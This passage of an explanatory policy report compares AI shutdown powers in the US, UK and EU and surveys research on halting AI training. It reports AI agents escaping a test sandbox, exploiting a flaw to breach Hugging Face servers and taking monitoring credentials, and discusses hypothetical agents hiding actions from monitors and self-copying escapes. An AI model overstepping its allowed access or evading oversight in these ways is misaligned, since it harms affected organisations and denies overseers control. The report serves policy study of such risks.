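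The bill places almost all of its duties on the companies that offer the models. A provider can redirect a hospital's requests to an older model, but it cannot train the hospital's nurses to work without one, and it may not know which of its customers' requests are urgent. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concluded that businesses would need a backup system to switch to if the government took their model offline. The bill leaves businesses to arrange and pay for this backup.

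### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

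OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's technical report. Agents that were supposed to stay inside the test turned a software storage tool into a message board, then used a previously unknown flaw in that tool to reach the internet. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. Inside OpenAI's network they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. OpenAI also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round their restrictions.

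OpenAI had several chances to stop earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. The model mainly responsible was an unreleased research model, so no customer depended on it and stopping the test would not have affected outsiders. The staff let the test continue because they misjudged the danger, and a better fallback would not have helped.

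The incident may also fall outside the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began during a structured test, which the bill excludes, and involved a model that OpenAI did not offer to customers. The government could reply that the test stopped being "structured" once the agents escaped, but the model's unreleased status would still be a problem because the bill covers only companies that earn money from their systems. This gap is serious because Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during tests before release. The Secretary could perhaps narrow it by changing the definitions.

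The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which would explain why it fits the attack poorly. The attack probably drew attention to a bill that Lieu had already written with other dangers in mind.

### The bill's prospects

By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. It had 12 cosponsors in October, two of them Republicans, according to *AI Kill Switch Act* on the bill tracker PRIA. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January; otherwise he would have to reintroduce it. He would be in a better position to do so because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on 18 November.

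The bill competes with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal that focuses on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make American AI less competitive, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article on Lieu's website. Supporters reply that reliable controls would make customers more willing to use AI for important work.

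The bill could also alarm allies. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had just asked American diplomats to push back against talk of a US "kill switch" on technology that other countries use. An order under the bill could shut down a model for users everywhere, and the bill would not require consulting any other government first.

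### The British amendment on data centres

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), which would have let the government make regulations allowing the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. Eleven MPs from several parties, including two Conservatives, supported it.

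The power would have applied only in an emergency in which important computer systems were compromised, an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and the result posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life. The minister would have needed only reasonable grounds to believe these conditions were met, and would have had to report to Parliament within seven days.

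The amendment paid more attention than the American bill to whether a shutdown would work in practice. The regulations would have required data-centre operators to:

- install the equipment needed to carry out an order;
- keep a secure communication channel for the Secretary of State;
- hold regular emergency exercises to practise receiving and carrying out an order;
- report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

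Breaking these rules would have been a criminal offence, and officials could themselves have closed premises or turned systems off. TechRound, citing Computer Weekly, reported that operators would get notice before a shutdown where possible, but the amendment's text requires written notice only after officials have used these powers. An operator could then have gone to the High Court, which could have cancelled the requirements or awarded compensation.

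The amendment would have covered the servers that run a deployed system. Perez found that no AI law in force does this. The OpenAI incident is an argument for such a power. Agents with administrator access to a provider's cloud and credentials for its monitoring tool might be able to interfere with a software off-switch. In that case, someone outside the company who can cut the electricity would be a useful last resort.

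The amendment would probably not have covered a secret model still in development, much as the American bill probably doesn't cover OpenAI's research model. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, the campaign group behind the proposal, said it would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil. But the emergency had to involve an AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre, and the amendment defined such a system as one available to many people in Britain or to essential services.

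The amendment also did not require the minister to consider who else depended on the data centre. A badly chosen shutdown could cause large-scale disruption to essential services, one of the catastrophes the amendment was meant to prevent. The exercises might have exposed this danger, but only if hospitals and other users had taken part, and the amendment placed duties only on operators.

### Why closing a data centre may not stop a model

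The main practical objection to such laws is that large online services are hard to shut down because they run in several locations. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* explains that companies spread their services out this way so that they survive a failure. The software responds to an ordered shutdown much as it would to a failure, by moving traffic elsewhere and starting backup copies.

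Suppose a provider runs a model in London, Dublin and Frankfurt, and each site is using 60% of its capacity. If the British government closes the London site, the other two rise to 90% and customers barely notice. If each site were instead using 80%, the remaining two would need to run at 120%, so the model would slow down or refuse some requests but keep running. Unrelated customers whose only servers are in the London building would lose them. A-Team Insight warns that in finance, this could take down trading systems and the systems that settle trades.

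Before anyone cuts its power, an agent may also have launched jobs on other companies' computers, given out instructions or queued payments, and those continue when the model stops. The agent's passwords also still work until someone revokes them.

A-Team Insight accepts that a shutdown could work against a system concentrated in one place, such as a training run in a single British data centre. For all other cases, it recommends isolating the dangerous system and leaving neighbouring systems alone. Operators would revoke the system's credentials, close its connections to customers and tools, freeze its queue of tasks and block its access to sensitive data. Someone would also need clear authority to make these decisions, and a plan for restoring service afterwards.

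This answers the objection only if the preparation is already in place. Operators need to know where each AI system runs, which tools it can use and which services depend on it. The Air Force's contractors took weeks to find Claude in their own software, even though they were not under attack. Without records of this, A-Team Insight writes, officials may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and switching off unrelated services. The amendment would have allowed the minister to name a single AI system instead of a whole building, but an operator that rents out computers may not be able to tell which of them are running it.

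In the June case, the order to Anthropic may have achieved more than closing a data centre would have, because Anthropic knew where its models were running and could withdraw them in every region without affecting anyone else's servers. A government would therefore normally go to the provider first. It would need to go to the data centre only if the provider refused, had lost control of its own systems, or could not be found, for example when someone had rented computers to run an open-weight model.

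### What became of the amendment

The House of Commons debated the bill on 16 June, four days after Fable went offline. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, cited the American order as a warning about relying on foreign companies. She said that Amazon and Microsoft held 70% to 80% of the public cloud market (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). She had spent seven years asking how much government departments depended on them, and had learned that nobody in government tracks this. A minister who closed one of Amazon's British data centres would therefore have to find out afterwards which public services had been running there.

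Another amendment in the same debate would have limited how many customers in one sector a company could manage technology for, so that a failure at one company could not bring down the whole sector. This would have reduced dependence before any emergency, but it would also have forced some customers to leave a supplier they were happy with.

MPs rejected all three amendments they voted on that day, according to the MP Valerie Vaz's summary, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Neither the shutdown power nor the limit on customers was among them. The most relevant amendment, which would have required a strategy for reducing reliance on foreign technology, lost by 77 votes to 255.

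Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a similar shutdown power in the House of Lords, calling it a "vital safety net". The government rejected the idea in September. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the same model was available or in development elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

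The government's argument is strong when the concern is misuse, since a criminal who cannot use a model hosted in London can use one hosted in Virginia. It is weaker when an agent running on British servers is causing the damage, or when someone is training a dangerous model in Britain. Mark Boost, the British cloud executive, told ITPro that the power was a necessary safeguard but solved only half the problem, because foreign companies and governments could still switch off services that Britain relies on. Boost has a commercial interest in this argument because he sells a domestic alternative, but the June order supports it.

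The UK government has proposed its own powers in clauses in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), a list for debate in the Lords. The clauses would let ministers direct organisations that provide essential services to stop using, remove or disable a supplier's products if those products could threaten national security, wherever in the world the supplier is. These powers are closer to the Pentagon's removal of Claude than to the June order.

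On 19 October the government tabled a further amendment to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the amendment as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere and test their products. Such a power might have helped in September, when American developers held back their newest models from British testers. It would be difficult to enforce against a company with no staff or servers in Britain.

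### The European Commission's power over models

Of the three, only the European Union already has the legal power to shut down models. Under the AI Act, the European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and its powers to do so took effect on 2 August 2026.

The Commission normally starts by asking the provider for documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission's scientific advisory panel can also alert it to a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU. Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that the provider follow the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

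Withdrawing a model takes it off the market, while a recall also aims to stop customers from using copies they already have. The difference is small for a model that customers reach over the internet but very large for an open-weight model, because a recall would depend mostly on users deleting their copies.

A provider that ignores what the law calls a "request" can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the provider with revenue of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of fines at the American maximum. A provider can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

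Before making a request, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any promises the provider offers legally binding. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond to a planned measure, but in urgent cases it can act first and hear from the provider afterwards. The model would normally keep running during negotiations, unlike in June, when Commerce and Anthropic negotiated a similar agreement while the models were offline.

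The Commission does not seem to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model since August. This is weak evidence about its willingness to do so, because only four months have passed and the early stages take place largely in private. Fear of American retaliation may also make it hesitate.

Like the American bill, Article 93 places its duties on the provider. The Commission can act only where "necessary and appropriate", and EU law generally requires proportionate measures, so the Commission would have to give some thought to the model's users. But the article does not require providers to offer those users a replacement, or require users such as hospitals to have one.

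### One emergency under the three laws

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday, an American provider discovers that agents running on its most popular model have been changing settings at water companies and hospitals in the United States, Britain and Germany, then deleting the records. Nobody has died, and the damage so far is about $20 million. The model runs in Virginia, Dublin and London, and the London building also hosts a service that stores hospital records. The provider's previous model seems unaffected. Assume that the American bill and the British amendment have become law and their regulations are finished.

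In Washington, the Secretary would not have to wait for more damage, because hiding actions from a monitoring system is a covered incident. After consulting two colleagues, the Secretary could order the provider that afternoon to suspend all agents or shut down the model entirely. The provider controls the servers in all three cities, so the order would also protect Britain and Germany. If the provider acted as quickly as Anthropic did in June, the model would be off by evening. American hospitals that use it to triage patients would receive a notice and, if CISA's rule required it, access to the previous model.

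The UK Secretary of State would have to believe that the risk was catastrophic, then contact the London data centre over the secure channel. If the operator could isolate the model, the model would stop running there within hours and the hospital records would stay online. If not, the minister would have to close the whole building, cutting hospitals off from their records during an attack on hospitals. Either way, the agents could move to Dublin and keep running. British water companies would be safe only once they disconnected the agents themselves, or once the provider or the US government acted.

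The European Commission could skip the ten-day hearing because of the urgency, but its staff would still have to establish the facts and justify the measure, so even a request within a few days would be fast. The provider would then withdraw the model from the EU. This would stop agents working for European customers, but agents working for customers elsewhere could still reach German systems.

| | American bill | British amendment | EU AI Act |
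|---|---|---|---|
| Status, early December 2026 | In committee | Not adopted | In force |
| Who receives the order | The provider | The data-centre operator | The provider |
| Likely time to an order | Hours | Hours | Days to weeks |
| What it could stop | Every copy the provider controls | Copies running in Britain | Supply to the EU market |
| Help for dependent services | A notice, and possibly an older model | None required | None required |

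Of the three, the American bill would stop the agents soonest and in the most places, because it applies directly to the provider, which is American. If the provider were Chinese, the US government would be in roughly the same position as the EU is here.

In all three places, hospitals would have to keep patients safe largely by themselves. Of these measures, only the British government's proposed power over essential services would apply to such organisations directly. A minister could order hospitals and water companies to disconnect the model and to reduce the effects on the public. The directions would have to allow reasonable time for each step, however, and a hospital without a way to triage patients without AI could not develop one in a day. Ministers would therefore need to give the order to reduce the effects on the public months before the emergency.

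## Research plans for keeping a halt possible

A few researchers have worked out what governments would need in order to halt training or stop every comparable model at once. The American kill-switch bill would not let them do either. In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they one day decide to. He and his colleagues think that AI systems far more capable than people could permanently disempower humanity or cause its extinction, so they accept sacrifices that would make no sense against a smaller threat, such as a hacked power grid.

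### A limit on training

Barnett builds on a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is banned.
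- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², anyone may train freely.

These limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek's R1, which Italy and South Korea could not keep people from using in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The limits would prohibit training another model that large, but users could keep running existing copies. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

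To enforce the limits, coalition members would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and gather all but the smallest groups of chips into monitored data centres. The cut-off is equivalent to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would check what the chips were being used for, and each country could check on its rivals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a set size.

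The treaty also restricts research that makes general-purpose models more capable. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they include the restriction because better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, the 16-chip cut-off would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Barnett cites estimates as high as a 60-fold improvement a year, which would require a cut-off below one chip within the first year.

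### Where dependence ranks

Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose the option of a halt and rates how hard each would be to reverse. The 15 ways fall into four groups.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | Someone defeats the monitoring |
| Training limits | Better algorithms; new methods that need less computing power | Training spread over many small sites; research restrictions that fail | |
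| Dangerous models | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can keep itself running | | |
| Politics | | Society depends on AI or strongly supports it; power over AI spreads to more countries | Company influence; states that refuse inspections; weak enforcement |

Dependence therefore comes in the middle. The five developments in the "almost impossible" column all concern knowledge or software, which nobody can take back once it exists. A society that relies on AI can still retrain staff and rebuild older systems, though slowly and at some expense.

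The ratings are Barnett's judgements, not measurements, and they don't show which obstacle will arrive first. Dependence could do permanent harm just by delaying a halt. Suppose officials put off a halt for a year because too many services rely on AI, and during that year a developer trains and releases a dangerous model. The release could not be undone, even if the country later ended its dependence. Barnett also thinks dependence and company influence make each other worse.

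### Letting existing models run

Barnett proposes to deal with dependence by leaving existing models running during a halt on training, so that hospitals and banks would lose nothing on the first day. This would remove most of c, the daily cost of the interruption.

But a halt on training might last for decades, so even a small daily cost adds up. If the halt cost the invented country $20 million a day in lost benefits, ten years would cost $73 billion, more than the $50 billion disaster in the earlier example. Against a $10 trillion disaster, the threshold would be about 0.7%. A long halt is worthwhile only against a very large danger, and these researchers believe they face one.

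A ban on training fails if the dangerous model already exists. The Pentagon's removal of Claude and the June export-control order both concerned finished models, which a training ban would not have affected. Barnett also defines a "catastrophically dangerous" model broadly, as one that could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to build another that could, or do either after being modified. He writes that companies are racing to automate AI research, so a model could meet this definition while still an ordinary, widely used product.

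Governments would then have to control inference. Monitors could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or verify that chips run only approved models. Either method would let harmless work continue, but it would have to cover the small groups of chips that a training ban can leave out. If rival states did not trust the monitoring, the last resort would be to switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it. That would cut off every user, including those doing harmless work, and cause the full disruption that comes from depending on AI.

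A training halt would also limit fallbacks. If a provider found a serious fault in its main model, it could not train a replacement of the same size from scratch, so its customers would have to move to older or rival models, which might share the fault.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once thousands of people have downloaded them, a government can order everyone to delete their copies but cannot check that they all have. If a developer has shared the weights with only a small group, the government may be able to stop them from spreading further, but it would struggle to show that nobody had already made another copy.

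A developer that deleted every copy of an unreleased model could still be unable to prove it to a rival government, because training puts copies of the weights on many different chips and developers save earlier versions along the way. Barnett calls this an unsolved problem and concludes that a company that had trained a dangerous model would need continued surveillance even if it never released the model.

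Governments therefore have to act before a model's weights are released. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* compares five plans for a halt and finds that most of them need limits on open release. According to the paper, such limits face no technical obstacle. The political obstacle is considerable, because open-weight models are the quickest protection for a country that fears losing access to a foreign provider, and a ban on releasing them would leave that country more dependent.

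### Concentrated supply and dependent users

The practical case for a halt rests on the concentration of the AI industry. A small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and a handful of companies supply the memory and specialised machines they need. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on earlier work arguing that computing power is unusually easy to govern because officials can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it. Cloud companies can also keep records and enforce rules. This concentration means an order can work very quickly, as the one to Anthropic did in June.

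Barnett regards this concentration as an asset and wants governments to preserve it. He recommends export controls on chip-making equipment, so that few countries can build advanced chip factories. He also wants fewer AI chips sold directly to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. Having few countries at the frontier also makes a halt easier, because each additional country means another government to persuade.

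The number of AI suppliers in a country and how much users depend on AI can vary independently. A halt order has to reach fewer companies if there are fewer suppliers, and it does less damage if users are less dependent. A country could have a single provider and hospitals that work well without it, or 50 providers and hospitals that cannot function without AI. A government that wants to be able to halt AI should want few suppliers and users who are prepared to work without them.

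The difficulty is that some remedies for dependence spread the supply:

| Measure | Places an order must reach | Damage if one provider stops | Damage if every comparable model stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent from large cloud companies instead of buying chips | Fewer | Possibly greater | Little change |
| Run open-weight copies locally | Many more | Less | Little change, because the copies must stop too |
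| Keep a second provider ready | About the same | Less | Little change |
| Keep older systems and trained staff ready | The same | Less | Less |

Suppose the invented country has three providers in ten data centres, and 200 hospitals then install their own copies of an open-weight model. The hospitals can cope with losing any provider. But an order to stop every comparable model has to reach 210 sites instead of ten, and if 99% of them comply, about two are still running. That may be tolerable if the worry is criminal misuse, since those two hospitals are unlikely to misuse the model. It is much more serious if the model could escape and copy itself elsewhere.

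Concentration has dangers beyond shared outages. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* describes a "compute divide" in which academics, smaller firms and most of the world's population have access to a tiny fraction of the computing power that the leading organisations have. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that central control of computing power could let established AI companies capture their regulators, suppress open-source research and help authoritarian governments. It also predicts that countries that import chips will resist, and the allies' complaints about discrimination in June suggest that this prediction is right.

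Keeping older systems and trained staff is the best of these remedies for a government that wants to keep a halt possible, because it reduces the damage from either kind of stop without adding machines that a halt order would have to cover. Barnett's five groups of recommendations cover chips, supply chains, monitoring, AI capabilities and diplomacy, but none includes preparing users to work without AI.

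### Preparing for an emergency

Leaders may not act until AI has already done serious harm. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* calls this a "last-minute wake-up" and lists four kinds of emergency measure for it:

- tracing a rogue AI system to the machines it is running on;
- slowing its spread, for instance by having cloud companies, financial services and online job sites verify their customers;
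- as a last resort, shutting down parts of the electricity grid or disabling electronics over a wide area, neither of which is certain to work;
- building circuit breakers into stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that a failure in one part does not bring down the rest.

Circuit breakers of this kind might also help during a pause, since the sudden absence of AI could start a chain of failures too.

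Much of the technology for a planned halt was not ready in 2025. Of the 35 measures the paper assesses, 15 faced no technical obstacle, 12 needed significant work and eight, including chips that securely report their own location, had no working prototype. Simpler tools have since reached the market. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single AI agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agents need.

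*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) contains the plan that deals most directly with dependence. Gruetzemacher separates accidents from cases in which an AI system deliberately resists control. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that suspend trading when share prices fall too fast. If a system resists control, officials would escalate from isolating one system, to closing cloud regions or networks, to cutting power on a scale that would itself be catastrophic. They would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

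Gruetzemacher suggests that a measure is justified once the damage from the incident roughly exceeds the damage the measure would cause. This is close to comparing L with c × T, but leaves out the probability that the danger is real. He concludes that governments should invest in preparing their countries to withstand emergency measures, starting with food, medicines and backup power, because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know the country can cope. He offers no data on how leaders behave, but the reasoning is sound and is the dependence argument in reverse.

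He also counts overdependence itself as a loss of control. In what he calls "slow capture", people gradually lose the skills to run essential systems and the collective ability to switch the AI off. His scheme assigns circuit breakers to this case because it is unintended. Circuit breakers seem a poor fit, since slow capture takes years and has no sudden event to trip them.

Automatic circuit breakers have a clear advantage over a halt order because they don't require an official with the courage to give it. They will sometimes trip by mistake, though, and these false alarms would harm dependent users most. A hospital, for example, would want a breaker that switches it to a working fallback.

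Governments have only begun to practise responding to AI emergencies. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers set out in advance who escalates what to whom, and hold regular exercises. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) expect economic pressure to push AI into riskier work, and call for broad emergency plans that are easy to carry out. They also recommend giving each AI system only the permissions its task requires, which should leave less to shut down when something goes wrong. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic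 AI Risk* (2025).

RAND, an American research organisation, runs exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants play the president's most senior security advisers and recommend a response to an AI crisis. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that companies share their own accident scenarios with governments for such exercises. The exercises are good practice for deciding whether to order a shutdown, but no systems are actually switched off, so they do not show whether, for example, a hospital could manage without its AI triage system.

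### What the companies want

Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, as they already do against regulation, because their leaders tend to believe strongly in advanced AI and stand to gain a lot from it. He also worries that companies could use their own models to persuade the public.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million lobbying the federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

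Election spending is much larger. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) found that AI developers, executives and investors had given over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the November midterms. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), some of those groups, backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, were trying to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them.

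None of these totals separates money spent against a halt from money spent on ordinary regulation, contracts or antitrust. The companies also disagree with one another. POGO notes that some favour more oversight, and *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) traces the midterm spending to competing visions within the industry. In late September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which falls far short of agreeing to stop (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

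Providers can argue that a halt would hurt the hospitals and small businesses that depend on them. This is a better argument than their own profits, and it will often be true, but it is weak against a halt on training alone. The leading companies would keep their customers, save the cost of training new models, and face no newcomers with better ones. They might resist such a halt less than Barnett expects, although investors who had paid for rapid growth would surely object.

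### Objections to a halt

Some researchers think a halt is unnecessary because countries can learn to live with AI accidents. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that accidents will be frequent because complicated, closely connected systems fail in ways nobody foresees. Jackson thinks the country that gains most from AI in the long run may be one that adopts it later but handles accidents better.

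Scher and colleagues reply that resilience is valuable but probably insufficient. Some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may be far cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defenders could eventually win, attackers may have the better tools first. The two sides mostly discuss different dangers, because Jackson deliberately focuses on futures between great abundance and human extinction. His advice would also make a halt easier, since a country that can withstand AI accidents can probably also cope with losing an AI service.

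Others object that a halt would delay whatever medicines and other benefits better models could bring. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that most proposals plan for an end to the restrictions for this reason. Lifting a halt could also be dangerous. If chips and ideas accumulate in the meantime, capability could jump suddenly, and governments that foresee the jump may keep extending the halt.

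Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once researchers had shown over several years, among other things, that they could make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Their limits on research would slow the accumulation of ideas, but chip production would continue, so far more computing power could be available when the restrictions ended than when they began. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes a plan that would stop chip production instead. That would prevent the build-up of computing power but could eventually leave users of existing models short of chips.

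The surveillance is another drawback. Governments would track chips, inspect data centres and interview researchers, and Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They answer that without a halt, a company might build a superintelligent system and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This answer is persuasive only to someone who thinks such a system is fairly likely, because otherwise the surveillance would bring very little benefit.

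The hardest objection to answer is that a halt could not be enforced. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Both countries would therefore have to stop and let each other check. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Frontier training also needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors could count. Military data centres would be the hardest to inspect, because neither government is likely to welcome foreign inspectors.

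Finke describes a stronger arrangement in which each signatory holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can halt their development by withholding it. Enforcement would be quick, but if the key also controlled the chips that run existing models, China could switch off AI services that American hospitals rely on, and the United States could do the same to Chinese hospitals. Both countries would then need fallbacks even more than they do now.

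Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and propose starting with smaller steps such as sharing information. An accident might create that will. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI system escapes and copies itself to rented servers. Governments delete every copy, and the scare persuades them that they need an agreement. But if Barnett is right that nobody can verify such a deletion, some copies might survive, and a halt on training would no longer be enough.
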